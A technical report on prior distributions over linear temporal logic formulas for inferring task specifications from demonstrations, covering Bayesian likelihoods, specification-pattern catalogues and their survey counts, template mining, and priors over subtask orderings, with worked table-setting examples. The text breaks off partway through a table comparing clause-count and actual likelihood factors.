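# Prior distributions over temporal logic formulas for specification inference

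## What is a prior over temporal logic formulas, and why is one needed?

Specification inference is the problem of recovering the rule of a task from examples of someone doing it. The rule separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. Researchers often write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for stating what must hold over the course of an execution, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to specify the behaviour of programs. A robot might watch people lay a table and infer that the plate goes down before the bowl. An engineer might give a tool the logs of a working system and get back a property to check in the next version. Any finite set of examples agrees with many formulas, so the examples alone do not determine the rule. The prior distribution over formulas, or prior, specifies before any examples arrive which formulas are possible and how probable each one is.

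### Propositions, traces and operators

The smallest parts of an LTL formula are propositions, statements about the world that are true or false at each time step. A simple table-setting task can be described with three propositions: a for "the plate is in place", b for "the bowl is in place" and c for "there is a collision". A trace records which propositions are true at each step of one execution. If someone puts down the plate and then the bowl without a collision, the result is the three-step trace ∅, {a}, {a, b}. A demonstration is a trace that someone produces by carrying out the task, and it counts as acceptable unless labeled otherwise.

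Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces. A task such as laying a dinner table ends, so work on tasks mostly uses the finite-trace version. De Giacomo and Vardi give its semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Holds at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold at that step | ¬c: no collision now |
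| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at that step | a ∧ b: plate and bowl are both in place now |
| X φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ holds there | X a: the plate is in place one step from now |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬b U a: no bowl before the plate, and the plate does arrive |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | F b: the bowl is in place at some point |
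| G φ (always) | φ holds from now to the last step | G ¬c: no collision at any point |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "¬F ¬φ".

At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because no next step exists. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of several such logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls this operator the strong next and also defines a weak next, which is true at the last step. With the strong next, "¬X true" holds only at the last step, so a formula can specify the exact length of a trace. Some formulas that differ in meaning on infinite traces are also equivalent on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ" both mean, on a finite trace, that φ holds at the last step.

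### Six rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose that in every demonstration the robot sees, the demonstrator puts down the plate, then the bowl, without a collision. Here are six candidate rules, each stricter than the one above it.

| Candidate | Formula | Rejects, though the row above accepts it | Three-step traces accepted, out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | (nothing) | 512 |
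| f1 | F b | an empty table | 448 |
| f2 | F a ∧ F b | the bowl alone | 392 |
| f3 | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | the bowl, then the plate | 280 |
| f4 | f3 ∧ G ¬c | the plate, then the bowl, with a collision | 35 |
| f5 | a list of exactly the observed traces | the plate, a pause nobody demonstrated, then the bowl | 1 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that every combination of truth values is possible, even if a plate vanishes from one step to the next, and that the only observed trace is ∅, {a}, {a, b}. For that trace, f5 is (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∧ X(a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c) ∧ X X(a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬X true). Each further distinct demonstration adds another conjunction like this to f5, joined by "or".

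All six formulas accept the demonstrations. The bowl and the plate are in place by the end (f1 and f2), the plate is placed first (f3), nothing collides (f4), and f5 holds by construction. Agreement with the data therefore cannot distinguish any of these formulas from the others, even though one permits everything and another permits nothing new. The teacher presumably meant one of the four in between.

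The two obvious tie-breakers pick formulas at opposite ends of the table. If the learner takes the simplest formula that fits, it gets "true", which Neider and Roy (2025) note is the smallest formula consistent with any set of positive examples in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas. If it takes the strictest, it gets f5. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) call the problem ill-posed because of the first outcome and describe the second as overfitting. They combine the two preferences by setting an upper bound on the formula's size, then looking within that bound for a formula with no stricter alternative. The result depends heavily on the bound, which somebody has to choose. They also cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no learner is guaranteed to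 identify an LTL formula exactly from positive examples alone, even as the amount of data grows without limit.

A single negative example, meaning a trace labelled "unacceptable", is enough to rule out "true". But *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) observes that a trivial formula separating the positive examples from the negative ones always exists, so adding more consistently labelled examples never rules out solutions that merely memorise them.

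### Bayes' rule for formulas

The Bayesian treatment makes the missing preference explicit. Write H for the hypothesis space, the set of formulas that the method can return, and D for the demonstrations. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, apply Bayes' theorem to formulas directly:

$$P(\varphi \mid D) = \frac{P(\varphi)\,P(D \mid \varphi)}{\sum_{\psi \in H} P(\psi)\,P(D \mid \psi)}$$

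P(φ) is the prior, and P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ is the rule. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of φ given the demonstrations. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. The formula with the highest posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula, which Shah and colleagues take as their best single estimate of the rule.

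The support of a prior is the set of formulas to which it gives nonzero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a formula outside the support has zero posterior probability however many demonstrations are observed. Shah and colleagues had this problem in a simulated navigation task, where an agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order and could visit points 2 and 4 at any time. One of their three priors generated only formulas that put all the points in a single sequence. The true formula was outside its support, so they left that prior out of the comparison.

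Reporting only the MAP formula discards information about the other formulas. In a similar example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot assigns probability 0.7 to "never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl", and 0.3 to the same formula with the added requirement that the plate be placed before the bowl. A robot that follows only the MAP formula may place the bowl first. A robot that plans with the whole distribution places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone, which satisfies both formulas with little extra effort.

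### What the likelihood can and cannot settle

How much the prior matters depends on the likelihood, and two kinds of likelihood are common. The simpler kind depends only on whether the trace satisfies the formula, and is high if it does and very low if it does not. In the table example, all six candidates then have the same likelihood, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the demonstration leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as would ten more of the same kind.

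The other kind follows the size principle: of two formulas that fit the data, the more restrictive one makes the data more probable, because the more permissive one spreads its probability over more executions. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum set this out for a guessing game with numbers up to 100. In the simplest version, each example is a random draw from the concept, so *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* gives n examples the probability 1/kⁿ under a concept with k members. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "even numbers", which has fifty members in the range, and "powers of two", which has six, from 2 to 64. Each example is therefore about eight times as probable under "powers of two", and the four together are nearly five thousand times as probable.

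By the same arithmetic on the table, one three-step demonstration is about fifteen times as probable under f4 as under "true" (512/35), and a second demonstration squares the ratio. In the navigation task, Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of likelihood under the same prior. The plain likelihood gave high posterior probability to what they describe as "simple, non-informative formulas" that had started with high prior probability. The size-principle likelihood moved probability to more complex formulas that explained the demonstrations, and concentrated it on fewer formulas as the data grew.

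But f5 accepts even fewer traces, so its likelihood is 35 times that of f4 after one demonstration and 1,225 times after two identical ones. More varied demonstrations shrink that advantage but never reverse it, because no formula that fits the data can accept fewer traces than a list of the data. The exact counterpart in Tenenbaum's game is "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which leaves only the four examples among the six powers of two from 2 to 64. Its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", yet hardly anyone would guess it. Tenenbaum avoids it by leaving it out of the hypothesis space.

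A second weakness is the assumption of random draws. People setting a table follow habits rather than sampling uniformly from the permitted ways of doing it. Using 71 real demonstrations of table-setting and one of their priors, Shah and colleagues obtained a MAP formula that required the fork to go down before the spoon. There was no such rule, but the participants had used that order in all but four cases. The size principle favors a restrictive clause that nearly always holds, whether it reflects a rule or a habit, and a prior that assigns low probability to extra ordering clauses is one of the few parts of the model that can counteract this.

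### Restricting and weighting

A prior determines which formulas are considered and how much weight each one receives. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) separates these two roles in its problem definition, which includes a collection of candidate specifications (the "concept class") and a distribution over that collection. The solution is the specification in the collection that maximises likelihood times prior.

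Mathematically, the first job is a special case of the second, with a weight of zero, but in practice they differ because demonstrations can overturn a low weight and never a zero. For the table, a designer might allow only combinations of templates, which are formulas with blanks for propositions, such as "always X" or "eventually X". This restriction removes f5, because no combination of these templates can list traces step by step, but it also removes every rule the designer didn't think of. The formulas left to weight are "true" and f1 to f4.

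Tenenbaum's number game is a small example of both jobs. Of all the subsets of the numbers from 1 to 100, he admitted 5,083, consisting of 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical concepts. He gave each group half the total probability, so before any data are observed, an average mathematical concept is roughly 150 times as probable as an average interval.

### Priors that nobody wrote down

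Many methods for learning LTL formulas have an implicit prior. For example, some methods try formulas in a fixed order and stop at the first that fits. That formula is the MAP formula under a prior that gives the first formula in the order probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, combined with the plain likelihood that assigns zero probability to a violation. Other decreasing weights would give the same answer, so the search commits its user to a ranking of formulas but not to a unique prior.

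The usual ranking is by size. Neider and Roy describe an influential method, due to Neider and Ivan Gavran, that uses a constraint solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on until one does. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) extend this line of work to traces that sensor faults may have corrupted. They also define the task as finding a minimal formula, arguing that shorter formulas are easier to interpret. Interpretability is a reasonable goal, but being easier to interpret is different from being more likely to be true, and a method that returns only the minimal formula treats the two as the same.

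Choosing the smallest formula can also leave ties. If the language excludes the constant "true", no formula of size 1 fits the trace ∅, {a}, {a, b}, but at least six of size 2 do: ¬a, ¬b, ¬c, X a, F a and F b. The formula ¬a requires that the plate not be in place at the start, while F b requires that the bowl be in place at some point. The result depends on how the solver breaks ties. Roy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that several automata (state machines that accept or reject traces) can be equally good under their own criterion, and their algorithm returns one of them.

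*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a roughly uniform prior. Its definition of the problem contains no prior, but partway through the derivation it gives probability zero to any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, and equal probability to the rest. Even equal probability depends on whether the designer counts formulas or the sets of traces they accept, because many formulas can accept the same set. On finite traces, for example, "always eventually b" and "eventually always b" are the same rule. If both are on the list, a prior that is uniform over formulas counts that rule twice, while a prior that is uniform over sets of traces counts it once.

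## Which formulas do specification templates admit, and which do they exclude?

Designers who deliberately restrict the hypothesis space mostly use templates, which are formulas with blanks to fill in. Any formula that the templates cannot produce has prior probability zero, so designers need some idea of what shapes real rules take. They usually get it from the catalogue in Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), compiled for engineers who check programs and hardware with automatic tools. Neider and Roy trace the templates of Shah and colleagues to this catalogue.

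### Eight patterns and five scopes

Each pattern in this catalogue pairs a common requirement with its translations into LTL and several other formal languages. In the table, P and S stand for propositions or combinations of them, and φ → ψ means "if φ then ψ".

| Pattern | Requirement | LTL for the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never holds | G ¬P |
| Universality | P always holds | G P |
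| Existence | P holds at some point | F P |
| Bounded existence | P occurs k times (or at least k, or at most k) | depends on k |
| Response | an S follows every P | G(P → F S) |
| Precedence | an S comes before any P | F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P)) |
| Chain response | one sequence of events always follows another | depends on the sequences |
| Chain precedence | one sequence of events always comes before another | depends on the sequences |

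Engineers wanted a catalogue because properties such as bounded existence are hard to write in LTL. In the paper's opening example, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called from that floor and opening its doors there. Expressing this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators.

Each pattern also has a scope, the stretch of the trace over which it must hold. The five scopes are the whole trace ("global"), before R, after Q, between Q and R, and after Q until R. A scope includes the step that opens it and stops just short of the step that closes it. Here is precedence in the last two scopes, writing ∨ for "or":

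- between Q and R: G((Q ∧ F R) → (¬P U (S ∨ R)))
- after Q until R: G(Q → ((¬P U (S ∨ R)) ∨ G ¬P))

Let Q be "the cook calls dinner", R "the guests sit down", S "the plate is in place" and P "the bowl is in place". If the guests never sit down, the "between" formula is trivially true because F R is false, but the "after-until" formula still requires the plate to be in place before the bowl. If the cook never calls dinner, both formulas are true whatever happens to the plate and bowl, so demonstrations without a call cannot refute either.

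Small choices in the wording of a template also matter. The global precedence formula requires S strictly before P, whereas candidate f3 for the table, (¬b U a) ∧ F b, lets the plate and the bowl arrive at the same step. Replacing the ordering part of f3 with the catalogue's version reduces the number of accepted three-step traces from 280 to 112, which makes each demonstration 2.5 times as probable under the size principle. Most people would nevertheless describe both rules as "plate before bowl". The catalogue has a variant that relaxes the strictness, but the designer has to know to choose it.

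### The survey behind the catalogue

Dwyer and his co-authors collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether their patterns matched practice. The specifications came from published verification papers, from researchers who had built or used verification tools, and from student projects in two runs of Dwyer's graduate course. Their subjects included communication protocols, avionics, databases and user interfaces. They classified each specification by hand, and 511 (92%) matched a pattern.

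| Pattern | Global | Before | After | Between | After-until | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 241 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Universality | 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Absence | 41 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Existence | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Precedence | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Chain response | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chain precedence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded existence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
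| No match | | | | | | 44 |

Response, universality and absence make up about 80% of the sample, and so do global scopes.

The survey used generous criteria for a match. It counted any specification that filled in a template directly or was logically equivalent to one that did. It also counted specifications that put a temporal formula into a blank (13 expressed "infinitely often P" this way) and clear mistakes whose intended meaning fitted a pattern. The most consequential allowance was for variants that the survey itself uncovered: 41 response properties that forbid some event between stimulus and response, and 8 that require the response at the next step. Without those 49, the match rate is 83%.

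The evidence is also partly circular, because the authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. They wrote 139 of these after the pattern system existed, and all 139 matched. Without those 139, 372 of 416 specifications matched, or 89%. The catalogue also seems to have changed what people wrote, since a third of the group's later specifications had a non-global scope, compared with 5% of its earlier ones. *Specifying Temporal Patterns*, later documentation for the Bandera specification language, reports that over 94% of more than 600 specifications matched, and that over 70% were universality or response properties. It doesn't separate the new specifications from the old, so it doesn't show how well the patterns fit specifications that weren't used to develop them.

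### Turning the counts into prior weights

Counts like these are tempting as a prior. Take the table-setting task and the five patterns with one or two blanks, all with global scope and with a single proposition in each blank. Three propositions fill each one-blank pattern in three ways and each two-blank pattern in six, which makes 21 formulas. The survey contains 429 specifications of these five kinds. Give each pattern its share of the 429, split that share equally among its fillings, and the prior looks like this:

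| Formula | Pattern's share | Fillings | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(a → F b): the bowl follows the plate | 241/429 | 6 | 9.4% |
| G a: the plate is in place throughout | 110/429 | 3 | 8.5% |
| G ¬c: no collision | 41/429 | 3 | 3.2% |
| plate strictly before bowl | 25/429 | 6 | 1.0% |
| F b: the bowl is in place at some point | 12/429 | 3 | 0.9% |

This is a poor prior for laying a table. It makes G a ("the plate is in place throughout") nine times as probable as F b ("the bowl is in place at some point"), although a plate that is there from the first step hardly needs a robot to place it. The first demonstration eliminates G a, so this error is harmless. G(a → F b), which requires the bowl to be in place at or after any step where the plate is, is a more serious problem. It starts out ten times as probable as F b and fits the same demonstrations. It also accepts fewer three-step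 traces (344 against 448), so under the size principle further demonstrations widen its lead. If the true rule is just F b, a learner choosing between these two formulas will pick G(a → F b), which a robot can satisfy by leaving the table empty.

The survey's counts reflect the kind of sentence it sampled. Engineers who verify a server want to know that it answers requests and never enters a bad state, and they usually write many such properties about one system. Someone demonstrating a household task has a goal in mind, and goals are existence properties, which make up 5% of the survey. The counts are direct evidence of what people ask verification tools to check, but for household tasks or social rules they are weaker evidence, showing only which forms of sentence people find natural.

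The raw counts also omit some templates: of the 40 combinations of pattern and scope, 17 have no example in the survey, including bounded existence over a whole trace. A prior that copies these frequencies would give zero probability to "at most two trips to the kitchen" only because nobody submitted such a property. Adding a small constant to the count for every combination fixes this, but it doesn't help with the 44 specifications that matched no pattern, since they belong to none of the combinations.

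### Robot missions and other new corpora

Robotics has its own catalogue, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019). It draws on 245 mission requirements about movement, extracted from 306 papers published over five years at four major robotics venues. Two of the researchers divided the requirements between them and labelled each one with keywords such as "patrol" or "visit". The team then linked related keywords in a graph, merged those that described the same problem, and arranged the result as a tree with 22 patterns as its leaves.

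Ten of the patterns concern movement, six avoidance and six reactions to events. The movement patterns separate meanings that the older catalogue leaves its users to distinguish. "Visit the kitchen and the office" could mean F k ∧ F o, which allows either order, or F(k ∧ F o), which requires an office visit after a kitchen visit but still permits an earlier trip to the office. Adding ¬o U k forbids that earlier trip. A fourth version of "visit" restricts repeat visits, and a fifth requires the robot to divide its visits evenly among the locations. "Patrol" has the same five versions.

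Some templates written for infinite traces express the wrong requirement on finite demonstrations. For example, the formula G F k ∧ G F o describes patrolling a kitchen (k) and an office (o) by requiring the robot to always eventually return to each. On a finite trace, "always eventually" constrains only the last step, so the formula requires the robot to finish in both rooms at once. If a learner used this template unchanged, no demonstration of patrolling would satisfy it.

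Menghi and colleagues then tried the catalogue on requirements and formulas not used to build it, mostly from Spectra, a development environment for robot software. Of 436 requirements in ordinary language, they judged 370 (85%) expressible, and the rest prompted new patterns. They found 102 of those 370 ambiguous, and two authors working independently chose the same patterns for only 112 of the other 268. Prior weights based on pattern frequencies are therefore likely to depend a good deal on who labels the requirements.

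Of 1,216 formulas already written in LTL, only 424 initially matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns. The team added variants of the reaction patterns, which covered another 442, and rewrote formulas that used past-time operators, which covered 129 more. They report a final coverage of 92%, but the total reaches that figure only if 127 statements about the initial state also count as covered, and the team says those match no pattern. Without them, coverage is about 82%.

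A more recent test had similar results. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) gathered 116 requirements from the literature on spacecraft, Mars rovers and robots aboard the International Space Station. They compared these with 28 existing patterns, drawn from the mission patterns and a later extension. The existing patterns fitted 41 requirements, and another 52 needed variants, most often because the requirement applied only while the system was in a particular mode. They wrote five new patterns for mission phases, data transmission, reconnection, staying inside a perimeter and keeping out of a zone. These covered 19 more requirements, counting one variant, and the remaining four were left as candidates for future patterns.

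Before any revision, the existing patterns fitted 35% of the formulas in the Spectra test and 35% of the requirements in the space test. The match is surely luck, since the corpora and matching procedures differ, but both figures are far below 92%. High coverage came after people had examined the new corpus and extended the catalogue to suit it. A learner with a fixed list of templates gets no such revision, so for an unfamiliar domain 35% looks like the safer guide to how often its support will contain the exact rule. Even a revised catalogue still has the gaps of its sources. Almost all the experts whom Etumi and colleagues interviewed missed patterns for handling errors and recovering from failures.

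Names can also obscure differences between patterns. The new keep-out pattern, G(m → ¬z), requires the robot to be outside the zone whenever it is moving. Etumi and colleagues call it stricter than the older "future avoidance" pattern, G(m → G ¬z). Under the standard meaning of "always", which includes the present step, the older pattern is stricter because it bans the zone permanently from the first step at which the robot is moving.

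### Mining every instance of a template

The simplest way to use a template is to return everything that fits it. Texada, a tool that Lemieux and Beschastnikh describe in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, takes a log of program runs and a template, which can be any LTL formula. It fills the template's blanks with events from the log in every way, by default never using one event twice, and returns every resulting formula that no run violates. Texada comes with 67 templates, including Dwyer's.

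The first example is a log of four short runs of a queue, with the template "x always precedes y". The log contains four kinds of event, so there are twelve ways to fill the two blanks, and four of the resulting formulas hold. Three mean that creating the queue precedes everything else, and the fourth means that no run removes an item before adding one. A second example, from the slides for Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh's *General LTL Specification Mining*, uses a login log and the template "y follows every x". The resulting rule, that authorisation follows every guest login, is based on two guest logins.

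In Bayesian terms, Texada computes only a support and a plain likelihood. Each formula in its output has nonzero posterior probability, but Texada does not rank them. Applying the same procedure to the 21 table-setting formulas and the single demonstration ∅, {a}, {a, b} leaves ten formulas. Four of the ten, such as "the bowl follows every collision", hold only because no collision occurs. Texada has an option to suppress such vacuous results.

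Joining all ten with "and" gives the strictest rule these templates can express for this demonstration. It accepts six of the 512 three-step traces, while the list f5 accepts one, so the templates limit memorisation. The rule is still far stricter than f4, which accepts 35 traces and is probably closer to what the teacher meant.

Judgement is still needed with a larger log. Lemieux and Beschastnikh also ran Texada on 87 traces, about 8,200 events, from a program that uses a stack. One formula that held throughout was that a call to "pop", which removes an item, comes before any call to "push", which adds one. This is backwards as a rule for using stacks. Lemieux and Beschastnikh found signs that the code checks for an empty stack, so the early pops were probably harmless. They noticed the oddity because they knew what a stack is for, and they say that telling correct invariants from incorrect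 ones may be difficult in general.

Templates vary in how much of a formula they leave open. Neider and Roy distinguish them from "sketches", whose blanks can also take operators or whole sub-formulas, so a sketch admits many more formulas. Other methods put an explicit prior on top of templates. BayesLTL, for example, chooses among seven templates.

### Leaving only the numbers blank

In the most restrictive templates, the designer fixes everything except the numbers. This is common with signal temporal logic (STL), a logic related to LTL for measurements that vary continuously over time. Its operators can have time limits, and its basic statements are inequalities. A template might be "for the first τ seconds, the gripper's force stays below θ newtons", with τ and θ left blank. The prior is then a distribution over the values of τ and θ, so inference cannot recover a rule about speed from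 any demonstration.

Even within a template, there is still a choice between permissive and strict formulas. Suppose τ is fixed and three demonstrations have peak forces of 4, 5 and 7 newtons. Any limit above 7 fits. The most permissive choice is no limit, and the strictest is just above 7, which a careful fourth demonstration at 7.2 might break. If peak forces are drawn uniformly between zero and the limit, the likelihood of a limit θ above 7 is proportional to 1/θ³. With a flat prior over θ, the most probable value is at the observed maximum, but the posterior gives a 25% chance that the true limit is above 14. Reporting only the most probable value would therefore be misleading. A designer who knows what forces grippers can safely apply could improve the answer a great deal with a better prior on θ.

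### When the true rule has no template

Joining the 21 table-setting formulas with "and" in every possible way gives at most 2²¹ rules, about two million. There are 2⁵¹² sets of three-step traces, a number with 155 digits, and LTL can express every one of them by listing traces as f5 does. Nearly all of these sets are rules nobody would want, which is the argument for using templates, but templates also exclude the few sensible ones among them.

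Suppose the real rule is G ¬(a ∧ c), which forbids collisions only while the plate is in place. In Dwyer's system this is an ordinary absence property, since a blank can hold a combination of propositions. A learner that puts one proposition in each blank cannot express it. Given the usual demonstration, the learner's strictest rule includes G ¬c, which wrongly forbids every collision. A second demonstration, {c}, {a}, {a, b}, has a harmless early collision and refutes G ¬c. The only surviving formulas about collisions require that the plate and the bowl each be in place at that moment or later. The trace {a}, {a, c}, {a, b} breaks the real rule but satisfies every surviving formula, so even the strictest available rule permits it. Further acceptable demonstrations can only remove more formulas, so the learner can never exclude this trace.

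*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot system whose pattern library draws on both catalogues. Four of its reference formulas fall outside the patterns because they combine propositions in ways the templates exclude. One of them, for example, forbids two propositions from holding together. The system passes whatever its patterns miss to a more general translator, but a purely template-based learner has no such fallback. Allowing any combination of propositions in a blank would also help, but it would greatly increase the number of formulas. Three propositions have 256 logically distinct combinations, so the absence template alone would produce 256 formulas instead of 3.

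Some rules cannot be expressed in LTL at all. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) examines six types of requirement that people might mean by "requests get responses", the most common pattern in the 1999 survey. Two of them require counting that LTL cannot express. One rule that needs such counting is that every request must get its own response, with no limit on how many requests can be waiting.

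Labelled negative examples can at least expose the problem. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) includes this mismatch in its evaluation. Its miner uses templates for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL popular for generating controllers automatically, and its stress test consists of 60 specifications that do not have that form, each with 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable traces. In the table task, if the trace {a}, {a, c}, {a, b} were labelled "unacceptable" and added to the two acceptable demonstrations, no combination of the 21 formulas would be consistent with all three traces, and the designer would know that a template was missing. Acceptable demonstrations alone cannot reveal this, because the formula "true" always fits them.

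## How can a prior express the order in which subtasks must be done?

A useful prior has to draw the whole ordering at once, because filling in templates one at a time can easily produce cycles. Three subtasks, such as placing the plate, the bowl and the fork, give six possible clauses of the form "x before y". If a prior includes or omits each clause independently, 39 of the 64 possible outcomes contain a cycle, such as plate before bowl, bowl before fork and fork before plate. An execution can satisfy a cycle only if all the pieces in it are placed at the same step.

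In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) built three priors that express the order in which subtasks must be done. Their model produced the navigation and table-setting results mentioned earlier. Shah and colleagues later extended it to negative examples and published the extended version in a journal in 2023.

### Global, eventual and ordering clauses

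Every formula in the model joins three parts with "and":

$$\varphi = \varphi_{global} \wedge \varphi_{eventual} \wedge \varphi_{order}$$

The form of each part comes from Dwyer's catalogue. The global part contains clauses of the form G τ, where τ is a constraint such as "no collision". The eventual part contains clauses of the form π → F ω, where ω means that a subtask is complete and π means that the subtask applies in a given execution. In Shah and colleagues' example, someone has to place a dessert spoon if the menu includes dessert. The value of π is fixed before the execution starts.

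The ordering part contains clauses of the form π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), which means that if subtask 1 applies, subtask 2 must not be complete before subtask 1 is. The model represents an ordering as a graph with arrows from earlier subtasks to later ones, and includes a clause for every pair connected by a path of any length. The chain plate → bowl → fork therefore gives three clauses: "plate before bowl", "bowl before fork" and "plate before fork". The third is redundant when all three pieces apply. If the meal doesn't need a bowl, however, "bowl before fork" no longer constrains anything, and only the third clause requires the plate to be placed before the fork.

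The designer supplies the propositions, the possible constraints and the subtasks. Inference must then find which constraints hold, which subtasks are required and which pairs are ordered. The prior treats these three choices as independent. It includes each possible global clause and each possible eventual clause with probability 0.8.

### Three ways to draw an ordering

Each ordering prior is a short program that makes random choices. The probability of an ordering is the probability that the program produces it, so nobody has to list the formulas or weight them by hand.

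The simplest program shuffles the subtasks and requires them to be done in the resulting order. With three subtasks, each of the six possible sequences has probability 1/6, and every other ordering constraint has probability zero.

The second program draws sets of chains. It also starts by shuffling the subtasks, then adds each one in turn to the end of the current chain. After each subtask, it starts a new chain with probability p_part, which is set to 0.3. Subtasks within a chain must be done in order, but separate chains are independent of each other.

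Suppose the shuffle gives plate, bowl, fork. Only the two random choices between the pieces affect the result:

- With probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, neither choice starts a new chain and all three pieces are in sequence. The six possible sequences are equally likely, so each has probability 0.082.
- With probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both choices start a new chain, which leaves no ordering at all.
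- The remaining 0.42 goes to orderings with one ordered pair and one free piece. There are six ordered pairs, so each has probability 0.07.

The third program draws forests. Each tree has one subtask at its root, which must be done before all the others in the tree, and the subtasks below the root can branch. The program shuffles the subtasks and inserts them one by one. Each new subtask either starts its own tree, with weight N_new = 5, or joins an existing tree, with a weight equal to the number of subtasks already in that tree. If it joins a tree, the program makes the same kind of choice again among the branches below the root.

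With three subtasks, the first always starts a tree. The second starts its own with probability 5/6, and if it does, the third starts its own with probability 5/7. The probability of no ordering is 5/6 × 5/7 = 0.595. A full chain requires the second subtask to join the first (1/6), the third to join the resulting tree of two (2/7), and the third to go below the second rather than beside it (1/6). The product is 0.0079, or 0.0013 for each of the six sequences.

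There are 19 consistent ways to order three subtasks, and the three programs weight them very differently:

| Ordering | How many | One chain, each | Sets of chains, each | Forests, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.595 |
| One ordered pair, third subtask free | 6 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| One subtask first, the other two in any order | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Two subtasks in any order, then the third | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
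| Full sequence | 6 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.0013 |

None of the three priors can express the fourth row, which requires the plate and the bowl to both be down, in either order, before someone lights the candle. Even the forest prior allows a subtask only one immediate predecessor. The priors exclude a larger share of the possible orderings as the number of subtasks grows. Eight subtasks have 431,723,379 consistent orderings, of which the forest prior admits 4,782,969, the sets-of-chains prior 394,353 and the one-chain prior 40,320.

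### Which prior favours long chains?

As printed, the forest program produces long chains much less often than the sets-of-chains program does. With three subtasks, the forest program puts 0.8% of its probability on full sequences, and the sets-of-chains program puts 49%. With five subtasks, an average of 1.3 of the 10 pairs are ordered under the forest prior and 5.2 under the sets-of-chains prior. With eight, the averages are 3.2 and 11.3 of 28 pairs.

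Shah and colleagues write the opposite, that the forest prior assigns more probability to longer chains, and they use this to explain several of their results. Their conference poster restates the forest program and the claim. The journal version repeats both, along with the setting N_new = 5, but doesn't link to code that could resolve the disagreement.

The claim would be correct for a much smaller N_new. With three subtasks, the forest prior gives full sequences more probability than the sets-of-chains prior when N_new is below about 0.32. The code may have used another value or a different insertion rule, but the printed program with the printed setting doesn't have the bias the papers describe.

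### Two likelihoods and a penalty

The model's main likelihood is "complexity-based". Each demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses multiplies the formula's score by 2ᴺ, so each extra clause adds a factor of 2 per demonstration. The argument is that N clauses have 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, and only one makes every clause true. If all the combinations are equally likely by chance, a demonstrator who satisfies a formula with many clauses probably did so on purpose.

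Shah and colleagues relate this to the estimator of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which compares how often the demonstrator satisfies a rule with how often random behaviour would. The two agree if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and random behaviour satisfies each clause independently half the time.

Counting clauses is a rough substitute for measuring how restrictive a formula is. The candidate rules for the table from earlier in the report make this visible, if each is written as a list of clauses in this template:

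| Clause added | From | To | Clause-count factor | Actual factor, three-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F b | true | f1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| F a | f1 | f2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| ¬b U a | f2 | f3 | 2 | 1.40 |
| G ¬c | f3 | f4 | 2 | 8 |

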